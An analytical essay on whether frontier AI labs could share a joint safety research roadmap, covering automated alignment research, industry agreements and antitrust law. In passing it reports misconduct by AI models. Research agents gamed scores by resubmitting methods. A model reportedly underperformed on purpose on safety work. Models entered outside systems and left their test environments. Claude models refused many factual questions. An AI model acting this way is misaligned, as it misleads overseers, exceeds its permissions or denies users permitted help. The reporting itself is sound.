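AI is now making some safety research much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result with the other four. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that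 made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents did just as well choosing their own starting point as starting from a human idea.

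In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a test of the same ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips they used to train and test the models.

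### Whether cheaper research removes the reason to share

If three labs would each spend $1 million on the same project, sharing it would save them $2 million in total. If the project's cost fell in line with the hourly rates in the experiment, sharing would save only about $53,000, which might not cover the cost of the meetings. The commercial risk of sharing would be as large as before.

The agents also benefited from sharing results, but a lab can arrange that among its own agents. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from seeing one another's results, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23 percent. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

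Cheap agents may increase duplication. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in published research. If several labs gave similar agents the same problem, the agents would probably try similar approaches. The labs would waste little money, but they might all miss a better approach. A roadmap could help by showing which approaches nobody had tried.

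The agents also need someone to define the problem. They worked on faults that researchers could already measure, and Chen and colleagues note that agents have no target to improve on when a failure has no benchmark. One benchmark isn't enough, because improvements on a single test did not carry over to others. Good tests for new failures are therefore becoming more valuable as the research that uses them becomes cheaper. Each lab sees different failures in its own models, so labs could gain by pooling tests even if they did the rest of the research separately.

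Labs also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The rate is low, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse on work described as safety research, which is another way automated research could fail.

The chipmakers' strongest financial motive, avoiding duplicated work, is therefore weak for labs and getting weaker. Sharing the cost of tests is a better reason to join.

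### A shorter horizon

The 1992 semiconductor roadmap looked 15 years ahead. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are improving.

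The chipmakers planned to share only research that was more than two generations, or about six years, away. Work that an AI lab expects to use within 18 months is more like the research the chipmakers kept to themselves. It is close to a product, so the lab is more likely to have a commercial reason to protect it.

Generations may be a better comparison than years, though. The chip roadmap's fifteen years covered five generations of chips. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so 18 months could cover more than five models. But chipmakers could calculate the fifth generation's dimensions in advance, and nobody can describe the fifth AI model from now in the same detail.

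Outside research can also take longer than the labs' plans last. A doctoral student who starts on a problem from an 18-month plan may finish years after the labs have moved on. The four-month fellowship projects and Apollo's four months at OpenAI fit better, but such short projects are poorly suited to problems that might take a decade. AI agents could shorten some of that work, mainly where a good test can measure their progress.

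The shorter horizon may give labs one reason to share. If a lab stops trying to explain its models completely, it loses little by helping universities plan that research, and it would benefit if they succeeded. One team's decision doesn't show that the whole industry is doing the same. But AI labs can't write a plan like the chipmakers', with firm numbers for 15 years, and a plan they could write would need revising every few months.

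### Whether experts agree on what is better

Chipmakers could measure the distance between two metal lines and agree on the answer, but AI safety researchers often disagree about which work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much they disagree.

They started with 93 research proposals people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

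Baig and colleagues then checked whether researchers in the other pair preferred the same proposal. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Judgements counted | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

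Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons. The 83 percent comes from fewer than 20 comparisons, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. All the proposals came from one AI model, and a larger difference in quality might have been easier to judge.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, including pairs written for different questions. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the preference 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time when it could reason at length, but only 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting. The other models did no better than chance. So AI agents that can find a good method for a given test can't yet replace experts in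 choosing which problems to work on.

Some of the disagreement looks easy to fix. In 32 percent of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, found its text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. A working group with time to prepare should make fewer such mistakes. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about how future AI would behave. Labs could settle some of these by sharing evidence from unreleased models, but that is the evidence they most want to protect. In a further 21 percent, researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily settle those disagreements.

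Even agreement wouldn't prove that the experts were right. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements about research ideas often reverse once someone has done the work.

A roadmap needs less agreement than TASTE tested for. Its planners would have to agree on problems and targets but could let each lab choose its own method, as the chipmakers did. For well-defined faults such as the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, they could use existing benchmarks. Newer dangers would be harder to plan for because labs would first have to agree on what to measure. The chipmakers had settled that before their first workshop.

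## What AI labs have agreed to share so far

No group of AI labs has yet published a joint plan for safety research, but since 2023 labs have pooled a little money, exchanged warnings, tested each other's models and signed an accord at the White House. These agreements are better evidence of what labs will accept than an executive's praise for cooperation, because they required labs to commit something.

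### A small fund for other people's research

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (Google), listed advancing safety research first among the Forum's objectives. The founders said the Forum would identify the most important open questions in AI safety and coordinate research on them, which is close to a roadmap. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

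Three months after the launch, the founders set up the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and four donors committed over $10 million between them. The donors were the McGovern and Packard foundations, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The money was for independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

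The announcement doesn't show how much came from companies and how much from donors. If the companies had paid for all of a $10 million fund, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each. Donors also contributed, so the companies' average was probably lower. The whole fund was about a twentieth of SEMATECH's annual budget. It would have paid for about 37 projects like those in Anthropic's fellowship programme, at $270,000 each.

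A company that stopped contributing would have lost little, because it could still read the published research. The small sums fit the theory that labs free-ride on one another, but companies might also have started small because the arrangement was new.

The fund also gave the companies a limited way to plan research together. Company experts were to join outsiders on the committee that advised on grants. There they could discuss which questions mattered without revealing what their own teams were working on, because they were setting priorities for other people's research.

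### Exchanging warnings

The founders also wanted a secure way to warn one another about dangers, and agreeing on one took 20 months. All the Forum's members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that let somebody defeat a model's safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt the training data.
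- *Threats* are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers only members. Members prepared for it by briefing one another on work they were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models.

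In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement and used it to make their models safer. Its examples were security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gave no figures for how much anyone had shared, and no example of a lab warning its rivals about a dangerous new capability. Of the information covered, such warnings are the most likely to reveal a lab's progress, and labs may have given few of them.

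Members have also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should respond to questions in biology and computer security that could serve good or harmful purposes, and to build datasets for evaluating the answers.

Labs can exchange warnings more easily than research plans. Suppose six labs each find 20 jailbreaks a year, and half of any lab's jailbreaks also work on a given rival's models. If all six share their findings, each lab reports 20 jailbreaks and receives 100, about 50 of which work on its own models. It loses almost no commercial advantage by sharing, since few customers choose a model because a rival's has a flaw they don't know about. The lab can also use the reports immediately, whereas a lab that reveals its research priorities may wait years for a useful result.

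The Forum hasn't announced any penalty for a member that receives the 100 reports and contributes none. The other five members could count its contributions, but they couldn't tell whether it was hiding jailbreaks or had failed to find any.

xAI and the Chinese labs did not belong to the Forum when its members signed. In February the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The members evidently think they would gain from a wider exchange, which makes sense if they fear accidents at other labs.

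### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. In August they published parallel reports titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could study the models' underlying behaviour.

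OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publish unflattering results about its models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but judged o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

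Each lab revealed little about its capabilities, because the models were already on sale and neither lab had to show the other an unreleased model or a research plan. The work took only a few weeks, and the labs called it a pilot.

WIRED reported at the start of that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Testing is safer to agree to than sharing research plans, because a lab can withdraw access to its model at any time if a rival misuses it, but can't take back a plan the rival has already read.

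No other lab took part, but Google and Meta later let METR test some of their internal models. They may prefer to have their models tested by an outside organization rather than a competitor.

### A standards body that is still a plan

Evidence from late September indicates that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although at least one news aggregator has described it as already formed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, calls the name tentative and reports that the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. The launch is planned for early 2027 at the latest, so it is not yet overdue.

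The fullest account of the Authority's purpose is *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also define what labs must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing institute.

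The labs had worked on some of this before. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists a May 2026 brief on reporting and responding to incidents. None of the Authority's planned tasks involves deciding what research to do next.

Members would probably have to commit staff time and delay the release of any model that failed its tests. It is unclear what would happen to a member that broke the rules, because the founders haven't set out any enforcement powers. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if they build a sufficiently capable model.

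The three labs first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order to create one, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and officials sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

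### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. President Trump signed alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

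Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four layers of protection:

1. It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
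2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

The companies share almost nothing under these terms. Each controls its own models, picks its own auditor and reports to its own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. Their only joint promise is to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

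Signing also required little change from the companies. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They had an obvious reason to mention hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

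Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and displeasing the White House. The companies have since agreed to deadlines for their internal teams and auditors. The Accord doesn't limit how fast each lab develops AI, so Gan didn't expect it to slow the race.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the Accord but stressed that it was only "a start". Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign because the text didn't settle their disagreement about common rules.

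### Why Meta refuses common standards

Zuckerberg, who had opposed a new regulator, reportedly wrote the Accord himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before, citing an unnamed source. Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about finding principles that the major companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped recruit them.

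The Forum's lawyers and experts took more than a year to agree on how to exchange warnings. The Accord took about a week, presumably because nobody had to disclose anything to a rival.

The Accord's text suits Meta well because it opens with almost the same principle that Meta holds. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta believes that no public or private body should govern AI, and that each company should take responsibility for making its own products safe.

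There is a reasonable case for each company answering only for its own models. A company knows its models best and can usually repair them fastest, and a lab that holds an industry certificate might become less careful about its own checks. But the case is weakest for accidents that harm the whole industry. If Meta answers only for its own models, it has no say over a careless rival whose accident could bring new restrictions on Meta too.

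Meta may also have a commercial reason, since three of its competitors would write the first standards and could choose tests that suited their own models. 李 reports a wider industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially developers of open models, with little say in the rules.

Meta has accepted some kinds of cooperation: it signed the information-sharing agreement as a member of the Forum, and it took part in METR's four-lab pilot. In both cases it shared information without letting competitors set rules for its products. A research roadmap would bind nobody, so Meta's stated objection wouldn't rule it out, particularly if Meta helped write it. Meta would find it harder to accept a roadmap whose targets later became the Authority's standards.

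### Holding back discoveries about cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit access to their AI models' findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses. They announced the restrictions on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, and said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

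Two days earlier, officials and the companies that had signed the Accord repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research, but the labs' joint statement announced no pause.

Each lab gave up some scientific credit by withholding its findings, but probably lost few sales. A lab that withheld its findings alone would have risked its rival publishing first and taking the credit, so a joint announcement made withholding easier for both. The labs announced no penalty for publishing anyway. No other lab joined the statement, although any lab with strong enough models might find the same weaknesses.

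### Two research agendas that no company signed

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a list of research problems for the whole field. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Chinese academics. Chinese labs are not part of the companies' own agreements.

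Bengio and colleagues sorted AI safety research into three areas: measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. They also looked for work that competitors could share without losing much. They compared AI developers to rival aircraft makers, which exchange safety information because a crash is bad for all of them.

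The document could supply the "problem" row of a roadmap, but little else. It has no numerical targets or dates and doesn't divide the work among laboratories. It names individual contributors and their employers, but no company promised to follow it.

The second document covers a single technique, monitoring the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. This reasoning can show signs that a model intends to do something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that labs could lose this advantage if they trained models in ways that made the reasoning unreadable or misleading. They asked developers to measure how well a monitor can use each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

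More than 40 researchers wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and researchers from Meta and several independent groups. Several of them can influence what their labs work on, but they signed as individuals.

It is hard to show that either document changed what labs fund. In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests for how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, much as Korbak and colleagues had asked. But OpenAI had published research on the subject before that paper, and some OpenAI leaders were co-authors, so the paper may have described OpenAI's plans more than it changed them. The effect of the Singapore Consensus is even harder to assess, because it covers so much of the field that almost any safety project would fit it.

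### What the labs have accepted

| Agreement or document | What participants share | Cost to each | What happens to a defector | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Money for outside research, mainly on tests | Probably under $2.5 million at first | Nothing | Labs other than the four founders, at the launch |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Staff and lawyers' time | No announced penalty | xAI and Chinese labs, at the signing |
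| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Access to released models, and test results | A few weeks' work and some unflattering results | Could lose access | All other labs |
| Standards Authority, planned | Common rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Staff time and possible delays | Undecided | Meta and many developers of open models, at first |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Regular meetings on standards | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Bad publicity and political displeasure | Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese labs |
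| Cryptography statement, 2026 | A joint promise to restrict dangerous findings | Some scientific credit | No announced penalty | All other labs |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | A list of research problems | Individual researchers' time | No company made a promise to break | Every lab, as a company |
| Paper on written reasoning, 2025 | Research questions and advice on one technique | Individual researchers' time | No company made a promise to break | Every lab, as a company |

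So far, labs have shared test results and information about threats more readily than research plans. Companies have signed agreements about dangers they have already found and models they have already built. Researchers who have written about what the field should study next have signed only as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

Only one category in the Forum's agreement might reveal a lab's progress, and it is also the only one with no reported example, which fits the fear of leaks. The pattern also fits the argument about free-riding, because a lab that reports a jailbreak can expect useful reports in return.

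The evidence is thin, however, because there are only a few agreements and the same companies signed most of them. Labs may also discuss research plans privately. They have little experience making agreements with penalties, so they may have started with the easiest things to share.

### Whether anyone has asked for a plan

Labs may have no joint research plan because nobody with much influence has asked for one. They have often produced what officials requested. In 2023 several promised the White House they would help outsiders find flaws in their models, and the Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as part of keeping that promise. Planning for the Standards Authority sped up after officials told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves.

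The roadmaps due by the White House's December 31 deadline are only schedules for installing controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them among the commitments each company made, which suggests six separate plans.

The AI labs that founded the Frontier Model Forum promised in 2023 to identify the main open questions in safety research and coordinate work on them. Since then, the Forum has hired an executive director and set up a grant fund and a confidential channel with protections for intellectual property and against antitrust claims. Its members have used these to pay for outside research, agree on definitions, write guidance and exchange warnings. They also had the means to draft a shared list of unsolved problems, but apparently gave other work priority.

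The lack of a request therefore explains only part of the gap. A government or a large customer could easily test this explanation by asking the Forum for a list of unsolved problems, without dates or the names of labs. A refusal would suggest that the labs object even to a very limited plan. If they agreed, they might still refuse the harder step of adding the forecasts and deadlines that made the chipmakers' roadmap useful to suppliers.

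## How antitrust law and government pressure change the incentives

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so a lab's lawyers may advise it not to plan research with its rivals. The legal risk depends on what the plan contains. A government can give labs reasons to join by bringing them together, paying for research or making safety a condition of selling a model.

### When an agreement breaks the law

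Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A lab that decides alone to delay a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts treat agreements among competitors in two ways. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the reasons behind them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

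The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, so a lab can't rely on friendly federal officials to keep it out of court. A private party that wins normally receives three times its actual loss.

### What the research statutes protect

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, three years before chipmakers founded SEMATECH, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must judge a research venture by its effects on competition. If the members have notified both federal antitrust agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, not the usual triple damages. Members that win a lawsuit may recover their legal fees.

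The Act covers experiments, testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information, which make up most of the work of writing a roadmap. It does not cover agreements that restrict what members sell or that divide a market. It covers exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing only if the research reasonably requires them.

Felstead points out that labs are assured of being judged by the effects of their conduct only if they are making or carrying out a contract. An informal series of meetings might not qualify. Labs could probably solve this by signing a contract to run the planning process, without promising to follow the plan.

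The limit on damages can change a lab's decision even when the legal risk is small. Suppose a roadmap is worth $20 million to a lab, and a successful lawsuit would prove that customers had lost $1 billion. The lab should stay out if it sees more than a 0.67 percent chance of losing such a case under triple damages, or more than a 2 percent chance under single damages.

### The legal risk of each part

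No court has ruled on a roadmap for AI safety, so the ratings below are a judgement.

| Part of a roadmap | Likely legal treatment | Risk | How labs could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of unsolved problems | Judged by its effects | Low | Leave out product plans |
| Dated targets | Judged by their effects, unless they conceal an agreement on release dates | Low to moderate | Publish only combined forecasts, or use levels of capability instead of dates |
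| A division of research work | Judged by its effects if the research is truly joint, but banned outright if it divides customers or products | Moderate | Leave every lab free to work on every problem |
| A promise to delay models | Possibly banned outright as a limit on output | High | Leave the decision to each lab, or to a law |

A list of problems carries the least antitrust risk because it tells competitors little about one another's business and doesn't stop anyone from competing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, treats exchanges about model flaws, malicious uses, incidents and defences as lower risk. It compares them to the technical warnings about hackers that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission approved in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity.

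The same analysis treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and spending on training as riskier under antitrust law. A target date can involve all three. If a lab tells its rivals that its agents will be able to finish a month-long project by June, the rivals can plan their launches around that. Publishing only combined forecasts would help protect capability secrets and also reduce this legal risk.

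Dividing the work is riskier because rivals might stop competing to find better methods. The 1994 chip roadmap avoided most of this problem by assigning work by how far off it was, not by company. In Felstead's example of a clearly illegal division, one lab takes business customers and another takes consumers. An agreement that only one lab would study monitors is less extreme, but it could still hurt customers because monitors affect a product's reliability.

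Guidelines that the antitrust agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024 gave research ventures some reassurance. Under them, the agencies would not normally challenge a venture if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. With six frontier labs, a venture of three would have passed this test and a venture of all six would have failed, although failing did not make a venture illegal.

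A roadmap that listed which lab was doing what would help expose free-riders, but it would also look more like an agreement to divide up the work. Each lab could instead announce its own projects without agreeing to stay away from anyone else's.

### Why a promise to delay is different

An agreement to hold back models limits output, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements without hearing the justification. The research statute doesn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell.

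Felstead compares four versions of a coordinated pause. If each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could well ban the agreement outright. In the third version, each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, and a failed test at one lab obliges the others to stop too. This is easier to defend, but one firm's failure still restricts its rivals' output. If a law requires the pause, the antitrust problem disappears because the labs are only obeying the law.

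Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the central difficulty is that the measures that make a pause effective also help to prove that the labs agreed to it. Labs need commitments, notifications and checks on one another to trust that nobody is racing in secret, and a plaintiff could present all of these as evidence.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

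A roadmap is easier to defend if it includes no promise to delay, because its members wouldn't have to persuade a judge that competition itself was dangerous. They could argue that the roadmap led to more research, less duplication and more reliable products, which are benefits that competition law recognises.

### Whether labs need a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said no waiver was necessary, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this to how airlines cooperate on safety.

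Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Amodei wanted to coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress, which is the riskiest kind of agreement under antitrust law, while Lehane defended safety cooperation in general. A plan that covers only research is the kind of cooperation Lehane was defending.

Labs might still hesitate to join a lawful plan. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal uncertainty alone deters them, since even a lab that expects to win an antitrust case must pay for it and endure the publicity. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. Felstead also suggests that fear of antitrust may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. That evidence is weak, because both labs had an obvious commercial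 reason to keep their unreleased models from each other.

Most specialists seem to want something between Amodei's waiver and the existing law. On a November panel described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), few of the antitrust experts wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many thought the agencies should publish guidance. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's commentary, Miller concludes that labs already have more legal room to work together than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

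### What federal officials have said

On September 17 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked.

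Some companies evidently contacted the government later, or approached other officials. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging" because he suspected the companies wanted protection from competitors.

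The Justice Department doesn't appear to have issued the updated guidance by early December. It published a memo on AI on December 3, but according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the memo is about how companies should use AI within existing law. The department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology. The two agencies have also been working on new guidelines for collaboration among competitors since February, when they asked for public comments. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance specifically on AI safety.

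Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan, instead of waiting for general guidance. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had written in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The department said the recipient, an adviser to shareholders, had moved into businesses that the letter didn't cover.

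A letter about a list of unsolved problems could be useful for years, but one about detailed targets might soon be out of date because labs would have to revise the targets every few months. No letter would bind a state or a private plaintiff, although a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

### A lawsuit over the slowdown

The day after Woodward spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

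The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

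In November, a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its case from the others', according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

The case gives labs a reason to be careful with any joint document. If several labs published common target dates and then all released their next models late, a plaintiff could cite the roadmap as evidence of a secret agreement to delay. The chipmakers' roadmap posed less of this risk because its dates encouraged companies to go faster. AI labs could reduce the risk by stating that the dates apply to safety methods and that each company decides for itself when to release a model.

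The lawsuit also makes it riskier for a lab to ask publicly for legal clarity, since plaintiffs may later cite the request in a complaint against the lab.

### The cartel criticism

Critics think the leading labs' proposals would restrict competition, whatever the labs intend. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that calls for stricter safety could help the top labs keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) similarly calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

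The American Conservative describes Amodei's proposals as a plan for a cartel, an arrangement in which competitors agree not to compete. It argues that established companies can afford expensive rules and new ones can't. For example, a $50 million compliance bill would be less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. It also argues that a slowdown would let labs cut their heavy spending on new models without fear of being overtaken by a rival.

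The last argument fits d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which rivals that plan research together do less of it than they would separately if little of it spills over between them. Labs guard their capability research closely, so planning it jointly might well reduce the total. They publish much more of their safety research, so planning that jointly would be more likely to increase it.

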